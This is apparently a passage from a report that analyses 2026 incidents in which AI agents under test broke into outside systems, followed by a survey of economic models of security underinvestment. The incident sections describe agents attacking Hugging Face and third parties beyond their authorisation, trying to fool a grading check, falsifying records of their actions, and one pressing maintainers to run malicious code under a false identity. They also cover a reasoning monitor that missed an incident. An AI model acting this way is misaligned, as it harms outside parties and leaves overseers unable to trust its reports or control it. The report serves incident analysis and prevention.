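- On 7 July, the tests resumed. Agents were online again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The failure to act matters more, and better alarms alone would not have fixed it. The monitoring worked on 27 June, and people looked at the result but treated it as a nuisance in one test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board even after the crash.

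### What the agents were after

Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), explains the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also says the agents were looking for solutions. METR read the agents' reasoning, the text a model writes while it works on a problem, and came to a different conclusion.

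METR found that the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they assumed that the program grading the test would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They put most of their joint effort into trying to fool this check, and hoped to learn how it worked from data on Hugging Face. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

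METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned information about the grading program and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The model classified grading as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications closely, and it considers the two motives hard to separate. METR still had better evidence than Hugging Face, which could see only what the agents did on its servers.

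Either way, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but the difference matters for prevention. Many agents had concluded that their task had no solution, so securing the solutions better would not have removed their reason to attack.

The agents also recognised that the attack was unauthorised. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged this but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. One agent refused. Another vetoed a plan to e-mail a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

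Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is consistent with the lack of damage to public models. The agents' honesty is more of a concern, because at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The falsifications METR found were small experiments, aimed at the grading program rather than at people.

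A weakness of METR's findings is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts, because they could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the summaries but says it might not have detected them. It also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

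### Anthropic's search through its own records

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found another set of tests with internet access that the search had missed. One of those tests contained a fourth incident, from January.

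In all four cases, an outside testing partner had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Anthropic gives these accounts:

| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
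| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped | Simulated, until it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it failed to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

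After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The wider search caught every case that Anthropic already knew about, which is some reassurance, but this doesn't show how well the method works on incidents that look different. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written so persuasively about being in a simulation that the monitor treated the claim as true.

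The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic had a full record of it. The first search failed because it covered only the tests that Anthropic thought had internet access, and Anthropic was wrong about which tests did. A developer that checks only where it expects trouble will tend to miss failures it has not thought of.

Meta's and Google's test incidents also involved an outside testing firm, Irregular. A few such firms may work for many developers, so one firm's mistake could expose several developers.

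### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute's case is different because the agents were supposed to be online. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran two hacking challenges 122 times in total, using seven models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's intended scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and another model took the other two in a single run.

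eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* describes the most serious episode, which involved a false identity. An agent pressed the people reviewing a software project, and their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. When somebody questioned its actions, it altered earlier records and considered continuing under another name. The project's maintainer rejected the code. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), all the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

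The institute noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It had fewer runs to watch than OpenAI or Anthropic, but its general network monitoring detected activity that the test was not designed to look for.

The accounts disagree about what the agents had been told. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the institute saw the lack of explicit rules about what the agents could not do on the internet as one contributing factor. OpenAI said that its model's two actions broke limits in the test prompt. Both could be accurate if the prompt restricted only some uses of the internet. Clearer rules could well have prevented some of the 19 actions, though it seems unlikely that an agent needs a written rule against tricking strangers into running malicious code.

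### Bad isolation or agents that overstep

These incidents can be read as ordinary security failures. Anthropic's testing partner left a connection open. OpenAI let thousands of agents share a vulnerable piece of software, and Hugging Face users had exposed their credentials. Developers had removed the usual safeguards, and OpenAI had given agents impossible tasks and a lot of time to work on them. Anthropic still believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

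The other reading is that the agents were willing to exceed their authority and bad isolation only gave them the chance. METR's evidence supports this most directly, because the agents had clear instructions and wrote that they were breaking them. OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. Its agents had sometimes earned rewards by tampering with their surroundings when the intended tools didn't work, and such probing became more common over at least one training run.

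Anthropic has changed its view of its own incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that the internet was simulated. Its researchers later restarted models from points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence the models saw. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

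Mythos 5 mostly continued its attack when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to interpret it as coming from real systems. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model stopped partly by luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

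An agent can exceed its authority without having a private plan. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks, and the agents at OpenAI were mostly trying to pass their test. The closest the OpenAI agents came to a new goal was helping each other. Some ran experiments because the results would be useful to the others, even though the experiments were likely to make them fail their own tasks. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and it thinks this habit carried over to a setting where nobody wanted it.

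The two readings are compatible, because an incident of this kind requires both an opening and an agent that uses it:

chance of an incident = chance that an agent can reach outside systems × chance that it attacks them if it can

In Anthropic's simulation of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. At those rates, if one test in 1,000 accidentally had internet access, 10,000 tests would produce about eight incidents with Mythos 5 and about three with either newer model. Reducing accidental access to one test in 10,000 would cut both numbers by 90%.

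That example treats the two chances as separate, which fits Anthropic's incidents because the connection was already open. At OpenAI, the agents made the opening themselves. Isolation that holds against one model may fail against a more capable or more persistent one, so a developer can't rely on a single measurement of its strength. Isolation had little to do with what happened at the UK institute, so the agents' conduct must explain more of it.

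OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the model's conduct) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym and cut off the test environments' outside connections. By 23 July it had shut down the work it knew of that used the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. This response fits OpenAI's conclusion, since repairing the environment would have been enough if faulty isolation had been the only problem. On 29 July OpenAI found one more version of the model still in use, which suggests that it did not have a complete list of what it was running.

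### Why there is no reliable rate

The rates of such incidents so far can't be used to predict what will happen when a company gives an agent access to its e-mail. The UK institute's figures give 10 runs in 122, or 8%. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs, or one in about 69 million of the transcripts it eventually searched. The first rate is more than five million times the second, mainly because the institute counted attempts at two hacking challenges, while most of Anthropic's transcripts had nothing to do with hacking or internet access.

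OpenAI's 700 attackers are also a poor basis for estimating how common such attacks are. They influenced and recruited each other, so they are closer to one large event than to 700 separate ones. A different test a week later might have produced no attackers or several thousand.

The test conditions probably make agents look more dangerous than they are in ordinary use. Developers told the agents to hack something, removed the filters and, in Anthropic's case, let them work for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch. In its own preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get. Anthropic says its own tests show that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents involving its models.

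The known cases may also be an undercount. Most come from developers that searched their own records and chose to publish what they found, and a developer that has not searched has nothing to disclose. OpenAI set the dates that METR's inquiry covered and could redact the report, although METR says the report notes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published, but none covered how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents.

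It will be hard to tell whether newer models are safer. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated. They were right this time, so the test can't show whether they would have taken the same actions against a real company's systems.

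## Economic models of why firms spend too little on security

OpenAI decided how carefully to isolate its tests, but when its agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion and bore part of the cost. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Externalities can also be positive. A company that cleans its infected machines stops them from attacking others, who pay nothing for that protection.

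In both cases, the decision-maker weighs only its own costs and benefits. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that this may lead private firms to "rational underinvestment", in which a firm judges its own interest correctly but still spends less than would be best for society.

### Which parts of security are public

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so many would rather let somebody else pay, which is called free riding.

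Only some security is a public good. When a volunteer repairs a flaw in a free software library, every program that uses the repaired version becomes safer, and one user's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Having fewer hijacked machines on the internet also reduces the danger to everyone, including owners who never cleaned theirs. Any number of firms can use information about a new attack at once, but whoever has it can keep it secret or sell it to subscribers, so it becomes a public good only if someone publishes it.

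Protecting a firm's own data is mostly a private good. An engineer who spends an hour on one bank's records can't spend the same hour on another's, and the first bank gets much of the benefit. *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) describes cybersecurity as broadly a public good and gives the software patch as an example. That description fits patches well, but not guarded networks or security staff, which firms have ordinary commercial reasons to pay for.

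Hal Varian, then an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the distinction to antivirus software in 2000. *Information Security Economics* recounts that a typical virus at the time used the infected computer to attack the website of a company such as Amazon or Microsoft. A consumer might pay $20 to stop a virus from wrecking her hard disk, but would be less willing to pay it to protect a wealthy corporation. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) describes another proposal from 2000, to treat insecure computers like air pollution, with tradable credits for vulnerabilities.

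### How much a firm should spend on itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend if it cares only about its own losses. In a simple version of their model, the chance that an attack succeeds is

breach probability = v / (αz + 1)

Here z is what the firm spends on extra security, v is the breach probability if it spends nothing, and α measures how much protection each dollar buys. The firm wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss. If a breach costs it L and an attack is certain to come, it should spend

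z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

or nothing at all if αvL is 1 or less. At that point even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar.

As an illustration, suppose v is 0.4, α is 1 per $1 million, and a breach would cost the firm $10 million. The formula gives spending of $1 million, which cuts the breach probability from 40% to 20% and the firm's expected loss from $4 million to $2 million. A second million would reduce the expected loss by only about $670,000 more, so the firm stops at $1 million.

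Now suppose that the breach would also cost customers and other outsiders $30 million, for a social loss of $40 million. The best level of spending for the firm and outsiders combined is $3 million. The additional $2 million would reduce the total expected loss from $8 million to $4 million, but the firm itself would save only $1 million, which is less than the additional spending.

AI could change α in either direction. Each dollar of defence buys less protection if attackers use models to get around defences, and more if defenders use models to find and fix flaws. The other numbers in the table stay the same.

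| α per $1M | Firm spends | Best for society | Breach probability at the firm's choice | Breach probability at the social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $0 | $4M | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | $1M | $3M | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | $0.75M | $1.75M | 10% | 5% |

Better defensive tools narrow the gap in spending but don't close it. A small security budget is also hard to interpret. The firm spends less than $1 million in the first row of the table because defence hardly works, and in the last row because defence is cheap. Some breaches happen even at the social optimum, so a breach alone doesn't prove that anyone underinvested.

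AI might also make attacks more frequent without weakening defences. If that doubled the firm's expected loss, with α at 1, the firm would raise its spending from $1 million to about $1.8 million. The model therefore doesn't determine whether AI will make firms spend more or less.

Gordon and Loeb are best known for proving that, for two broad families of breach functions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without the investment. In the version used here the ceiling is 25%, so the firm that spends $1 million against an expected loss of $4 million is spending the maximum. Both ceilings are based only on the firm's own loss. In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added externalities to the model, which raises the 37% ceiling by 37% of outsiders' expected loss. That loss is $12 million in the example, so the 37% ceiling rises from about $1.5 million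 to $5.9 million.

In one of the two families, it doesn't pay to protect very vulnerable information, because a little more security makes almost no difference. In Gordon and Loeb's example, a firm with a potential loss of $400,000 should spend nothing if its vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. An AI agent that strangers can nearly always hijack may be in a similar position, although its owner could still reduce its access, an option the model doesn't include.

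A breach of open-source software can cost users far more than it costs the volunteer who maintains it. Suppose the maintainer would lose $50,000 in time and reputation, and the users $40 million. With α at 1, αvL for the maintainer is 0.02, far below the point at which any spending pays. The model leaves out pride and a sense of responsibility, which lead many maintainers to repair flaws anyway. But it does explain why companies that depend on free software can't count on its maintainers to pay for a security audit.

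The model is also limited by its assumptions that attackers don't react to what the firm does and that the firm can buy security in amounts as small as it likes. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so their ceiling is of little use in deciding what a company should spend to keep a hostile state from stealing its model weights. They also acknowledge that there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities the formula requires.

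### When protection depends on the neighbours

A firm can spend sensibly on its own defences and still suffer because a business partner did not. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) starts with the example of airlines. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen. The paper then applies the same reasoning to computer networks.

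In a simple example, two identical firms would each lose 100 in a breach. An unprotected firm has a 0.2 chance of a direct breach. Protection costs 18 and removes that risk, but it does not stop an attack that arrives through the other firm. If the other firm is unprotected, the chance of such an attack is also 0.2. The table shows each firm's expected cost.

| | Firm B invests | Firm B does not invest |
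|---|---|---|
| Firm A invests | A: 18, B: 18 | A: 38, B: 20 |
| Firm A does not invest | A: 20, B: 38 | A: 36, B: 36 |

The 36 is 20 from direct risk plus 16 from contagion. Contagion adds 16 rather than 20 because a second breach does no further damage.

If B invests, A pays 18 with protection and 20 without it, so A invests too. If B doesn't, A pays 38 with protection and 36 without it, so A doesn't invest either. Both firms investing and neither investing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own decision. Two firms that each expect the other not to invest can stay unprotected and pay 36 each, although they would pay only 18 each if both invested.

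The remedy depends on what protection costs. If it costs 18, each firm only needs confidence that the other will invest, which an industry standard might provide. Once both have invested, neither gains by stopping. A fine of slightly more than 2 for being unprotected would also be enough, because investing would then be cheaper whatever the other firm did. If protection costs 25, a promise to invest would not be enough, because each firm could save 5 by breaking it, even though both would be better off if both invested. If AI reduces the cost to 15, no remedy is needed, because each firm invests whatever the other does.

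Firms in larger networks have less reason to be the first to invest in protection. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computers, one unprotected machine can infect all the others. With the same risks as above, a firm with one unprotected neighbour invests if protection costs less than 16, while a firm with nine invests only if it costs less than 2.7. As the number of unprotected neighbours grows without limit, the amount a firm is willing to pay approaches zero.

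In later work, Heal and Kunreuther studied firms that differ from each other and found conditions under which a few firms changing their behaviour leads the rest to change too. Suppose three firms face the same risks, but protection costs them 13, 15 and 18. If none has invested yet, each would pay at most 12.8, so none invests. A subsidy of 1 to the first firm is enough to get all three to invest. It lowers that firm's cost to 12, so the firm invests. The second firm then has only one unprotected neighbour and would pay up to 16, so it invests too. The third then has no unprotected neighbours and would pay up to 20, so it also invests.

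AI agents may increase the contagion risk because they read each other's messages and act on them. If connecting two firms' agents raised that risk from 0.05 to 0.2, the most a firm would pay for security while its neighbour was unprotected would fall from 19 to 16. A firm facing a cost of 18 would previously have invested whatever its neighbour did, but would now invest only if its neighbour did too. The incentive is even weaker for someone whose agent spreads the OpenClaw worm without running the worm's harmful command, because an owner who suffers no visible damage has little reason to switch on the sandbox.

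AI developers and open-source maintainers also depend on how careful others are. Several developers can use the same outside testing firm, and a maintainer who guards a project closely may still import tampered code from another. But the model probably exaggerates how helpless they are, because in it, no amount of spending protects a firm from contagion. Real firms can divide their networks or check code before importing it, though it is harder to isolate an AI agent whose job is to read what strangers send.

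### Whose effort counts

Security can depend on everyone's combined work or on one person's. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases, using city walls as an example. In the total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. In the weakest-link case, only the wall's lowest point matters. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

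Reviewing shared software is close to the total-effort case. Suppose ten companies rely on the same library, and each audit costs $60,000. Later audits find fewer flaws, so the benefit falls each time:

| Audit | Saves each company | Saves all ten | Would one company pay? | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $80,000 | $800,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | $30,000 | $300,000 | No | Yes |
| Third | $10,000 | $100,000 | No | Yes |
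| Fourth | $4,000 | $40,000 | No | No |

One company pays for the first audit, the other nine free ride, and nobody pays for the second or third. If the number of companies doubles to 20, a fourth audit becomes worthwhile for the group, but a company acting alone would still pay for only one. Varian proves more generally that as the number of identical users grows, the best total effort rises but the effort they actually make stays the same. Popular open-source software can therefore be the most neglected relative to its importance, unless its users agree to share the cost.

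The weakest-link case is more hopeful when everyone has the same costs and benefits, because nobody gains by doing less than the others and the best outcome for each is also the best for all. They can still get stuck at a lower level of security, as in Kunreuther and Heal's game. When costs and benefits differ, whoever gains least from security relative to its cost sets the level for everyone, and each new participant may be that person.

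Limits on criminal use of AI models are partly of this kind. An attacker can choose among many models, so one developer's strict refusals achieve less when another offers an equally capable model without them. This weakens the careful developer's incentive to maintain them. The comparison isn't exact, because having to use a weaker model or losing an account still hinders the attacker.

In the best-shot case, one good result serves everyone. If several companies look for a flaw in the same program, the first to find and publish a working fix protects all the program's users. An AI company with an unusually good model for finding flaws could do this for much of the software that others rely on. In Varian's model, the party with the most to gain relative to its cost does all the work, as in the total-effort case, but it does too little because it counts only its own benefit.

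Varian also adds an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. The outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of effort to the potential gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort, and the attacker keeps going anyway. Cheap AI attacks could move firms from the first situation to the second, and a worm that costs almost nothing per victim is the extreme case.

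This result differs from the Gordon–Loeb example, in which a firm facing better attackers stopped spending altogether, because the two models make different assumptions about whether defence still works. In Varian's model, a unit of defence always offsets a unit of attack, whereas in the example α fell, so each dollar of defence bought less protection. A patch for a known flaw probably fits Varian's assumption better, since it blocks that flaw however many attackers try it. Filters against prompt injection seem closer to the low-α case, because adaptive attackers often beat them in tests.

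### Quality that buyers can't see

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to technical shortcomings. One of his explanations was that sellers know more about their products than buyers do. The paper helped to start the economic study of security.

The economist George Akerlof showed that when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones ("lemons"), the bad cars can drive the good ones out of the market. The same can happen with AI agents. Suppose a secure agent costs its maker $100 a year per user and is worth $120 to a buyer, while an insecure one costs $50 and is worth $70. A buyer who can't tell them apart, and thinks that half are secure, will pay at most $95. The secure agent's maker would lose money at that price, so it leaves the market. Buyers end up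 with the insecure agent, although they would have paid enough for the secure one if they could have identified it.

Healey and colleagues write that even a company's chief security officer can't easily judge whether a product is secure. The near-zero failure rates that developers published for their prompt-injection defences are an example. Large customers have less difficulty because they can run their own tests or write security requirements into a contract. Open-source maintainers face a related problem, because a company choosing between two free libraries can see which is more popular but can't easily tell which maintainer spent longer looking for flaws.

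Buyers also can't observe much of what a supplier does after the sale. Khalid's *Using Economic Theory to Dissect Cyber Espionage* applies this to the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, an e-mail server program. Many organisations had hired outside firms to maintain their servers. Some of those firms were slow to install the patches, and their clients often didn't know how urgent the patches were. Khalid's is a student paper that relies on other people's accounts of the case, but the problem is common where one party does the work and another bears the risk. Companies that hire outside firms to run their AI agents could face it too.

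Firms also have less incentive to prevent a loss if they can pass it on to someone else. The *Economics and Security Resource Page*, which Anderson maintained, describes an analysis of cash-machine fraud which found that banks suffered less fraud in countries where customers had strong rights. Banks there couldn't dismiss complaints, so they took more care. Those countries may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Software companies can often pass losses on to users through terms of service that waive the company's liability. If an AI agent's developer does this, a customer whose agent leaks data may bear a loss that only the developer could have prevented cheaply.

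This doesn't mean developers should always pay. Varian finds that in the total-effort case, the party who can prevent a failure most cheaply should bear the cost the failure imposes on others. If an agent is hijacked, that party might be the developer who trained the model or the user who gave the agent a bank password it didn't need. In the weakest-link case, making one party pay for every failure doesn't generally lead everyone to make the right effort, and Varian recommends holding liable only those who took less than the required care.

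### The pressure to release early

Anderson's 2001 paper also gave a reason software companies release products before they are secure. Many programs become more valuable as more people use them, because users can exchange files and other companies write compatible products. An early lead can therefore decide which company dominates the market, so it is rational to release quickly and fix flaws later. The argument applies to AI agents to the extent that customers find it hard to switch once they have connected an agent to their files and tools.

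Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman made a related argument about AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger. Better information about rivals' progress can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risk. They model the risk of an AI disaster, not everyday security spending, and they assume that being first is worth a great deal.

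In the Gordon–Loeb example, competition could add to the underinvestment caused by the externality. Suppose that every $1 million of security work also delays a release and costs the firm $1 million in sales. Security is now twice as expensive for the firm, so the firm cuts its security spending from $1 million to about $410,000. If the lost sales go to an equally good rival, society loses nothing from the delay, and the socially optimal spending is still $3 million.

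Users would lose something if the delay kept a useful product from them, so the true gap would be smaller. A company can also lose its lead through a serious breach. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model involved in the Hugging Face attack, which shows that a developer will sometimes accept a delay, at least after the harm has become public. Competition affects the other two groups less directly. Companies may adopt agents because their rivals are adopting them, before working out how to limit them. A developer in a hurry also has less time to review the free software in its product and leaves more of that work to unpaid maintainers.

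### The case against market failure

The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, published the most direct challenge to these arguments. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure* calls it "a colossal error" to infer a market failure whenever one finds an externality. The paper concludes that the alleged failures in cybersecurity are at least much smaller than they appear.

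An externality affects a firm's decision only when a security measure is worth buying for everyone together but not for the firm alone. Suppose a measure costs a bank $1 million, saves it $1.5 million and saves other people $6 million. The externality is large, but the bank buys the measure for its own benefit. This is hard to see in Gordon and Loeb's model because on its smooth curve there is always a little more security to buy. In practice, security often comes in large pieces, and a firm that has already bought the important ones may have little left to add.

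People can also deal with externalities by private agreement. In 2004 the large credit card companies set up a common security standard, which businesses that handle card payments must follow or face penalties. This works because the card companies have a contract with everyone in the chain. The victims of a hijacked television box would find it much harder to reach an agreement with its owner, since neither knows the other exists. The objection is therefore weak for damage among strangers, though it is strong for companies and their suppliers.

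Some models predict too much security. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, in *Network Security and Contagion*, found that when some firms in a network underinvest, others may overinvest to compensate. In some of their examples, the overall chance of infection is lower than would be best for society, because the protection costs more than it is worth. Protection in their model works against attacks from any direction, so a firm with careless neighbours has more reason to invest. In Kunreuther and Heal's game, such a firm has less reason to invest, because protection doesn't work against an attack that comes through a neighbour.

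Firms can also overinvest when attackers choose their victims. *The economics of cyber risk* (Abrardi, Comino and Grassini, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that one firm's strong defences can make weaker firms more attractive targets. For example, an attacker might hit the weaker of two firms, choosing at random if they are equally strong, and cause a loss of 100. With no spending, each firm expects to lose 50. Either firm could escape by spending 10 if the other spent nothing, so both spend 10. They are then equally strong again, and each still expects to lose 50 in addition to the 10 it spent.

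This argument holds only if the attacker must choose between the two firms. A criminal who can handle only one victim at a time must choose, but an automated attack that costs almost nothing per victim can hit both. If AI makes more such attacks profitable, firms will have less reason to compete to look hardest to rob, and underinvestment will become the more likely problem. Skilled attackers who pick a few valuable targets would still give firms that reason to compete.

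In *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*, Baksy and Caratelli (2026) include both effects in a model of the whole economy. Attackers in the model look for the most attractive firms, and successful attacks reduce productivity across the economy. With numbers chosen to resemble the United States, the subsidy that maximises total output leads firms to raise their security investment by almost 11% on average. This shortfall is much smaller than the threefold difference in the Gordon–Loeb example, which used invented numbers. The finding that firms underinvest also depends partly on the assumption that attacks harm everybody's productivity. In the same model, compensating firms after an attack reduces output.

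Even if a market fails, a regulator may do worse. In the Gordon–Loeb example with α at 1, the firm spends $1 million on security, and the total social cost, which is security spending plus expected losses, is $9 million. Requiring the firm to spend $3 million would reduce that total to $7 million, and any requirement between $1 million and $7 million would be an improvement. A requirement above $7 million would make the total cost higher than it would be with no rule. The regulator could also be wrong about the externality. If outsiders would lose nothing, the same $3 million rule would raise the total cost from $3 million to $4 million.

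To set a sensible rule, a regulator must know roughly how much of the damage falls on outsiders and how much of it more spending would prevent. Healey and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to regulation than the Mercatus paper, find that the literature on cybersecurity market failures is thin and mostly anecdotal. They quote Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, who complained that there was little good work on the gap between the risk a business has its own reasons to reduce and the risk society needs it to reduce.

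## What data on losses and budgets say about underinvestment

Firms underinvest in security if spending one more dollar on it would save society more than a dollar. To check this, a researcher has to know how far the extra spending reduces the chance of a breach, as well as what a breach costs the firm and everyone else:

net benefit to society = reduction in breach probability × (firm's loss + outsiders' loss) − cost of the measure

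Suppose a $100,000 measure would cut a firm's yearly breach risk from 5% to 4%, and a breach would cost the firm $6 million and outsiders $9 million. The measure would save the firm an average of $60,000 a year, so the firm sensibly declines it. But it would save the firm and outsiders a combined $150,000, so the firm is underinvesting. If the measure cut the risk by only half a percentage point, the combined saving would be $75,000, and the firm would be right to decline it.

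A breach costs $15 million in both cases, so a large loss doesn't show that a firm underinvested. A small budget doesn't show it either, as the Gordon–Loeb example illustrates.

### What NotPetya cost other companies

Russian military intelligence released NotPetya in June 2017 to paralyse Ukrainian banks, firms and government offices. The malware arrived through tax software widely used in Ukraine and spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) measured what the attack cost companies that did business with the victims.

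The researchers identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly. Their reported losses ranged from $15 million at the advertising firm WPP to $670 million at the drug maker Merck, and totaled about $1.8 billion. The researchers then found 233 customers of the eight and compared them with firms of similar size in the same industry and country whose suppliers were not hit. For example, one maker of medical equipment might ship its goods with Maersk, which NotPetya hit, and another with Evergreen Marine, which it didn't. If their profits moved together until 2017 and the Maersk customer then fell behind, the attack is the likely reason. Profits in the two groups did follow similar trends before the attack.

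Afterwards, the customers' yearly operating profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison firms. The typical firm in the sample earned about 5% of its assets, so the drop was roughly a quarter of normal profits. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1% to 2.5%. Profits fell by 2.9% of assets for customers with one to four suppliers in the affected industry, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The researchers found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' own customers.

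Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses, and call that figure conservative. The total is much less certain than the finding that customers lost profits. It matches 1.3% of the customers' *profits*, calculated from the paper's summary statistics, but the estimated fall was 1.3% of their *assets*. Applying the estimate to assets would give an implausible total of more than $100 billion a year, mostly from the largest quarter of the customers. The method gives small and large customers equal weight, so it is better suited to estimating a typical effect than a total in dollars.

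Rivals may also have gained some of what the customers lost. If a firm that shipped with Maersk lost an order to one that shipped with Evergreen, society lost much less than the first firm did.

The study is good evidence of an externality, but it doesn't show what better security would have cost. Some precautions were available. Microsoft had already released a patch for a flaw that NotPetya used, although the malware could steal passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones. WPP's losses were limited because its systems were not fully integrated. To show that the eight companies underinvested, a study would have to compare what faster patching or divided networks would have cost them with the losses these measures would have prevented. Customers could also have protected themselves by using more suppliers, which might have been cheaper.

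The victims also bore some of the cost of the harm to their customers, because affected customers were more likely to stop doing business with them, mostly in the year after the attack. A supplier that expects to lose customers this way has its own reason to invest in security.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) describes a more recent attack, which stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks in 2025 and affected more than 5,000 suppliers. The company reported £196 million in cyber-related costs, while the estimated loss to the British economy was £1.9 billion. The company's revenue also fell by nearly 25%, or about £1.6 billion, to £4.9 billion. Lost revenue is not the same as lost profit, but the company's own loss was probably well above £196 million, so these figures do not show that outsiders bore nine tenths of the damage.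 Taxpayers took on some risk too, because the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to stabilise the supply chain.

### What shareholders lose

*What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang et al., 2018) found that attacks hurt firms when the attackers took consumers' financial information, but seemed to have little effect otherwise. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang et al., 2021) reports that when attackers do take such information, shareholders lose much more than the attack's out-of-pocket costs.

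In their model, if investors and customers already knew how exposed a firm was, a successful attack would just be bad luck. The firm would pay to clean up, but its reputation would stay the same. The additional fall in the share price therefore suggests that people learned something from the attack, perhaps that the firm was more exposed than they had thought.

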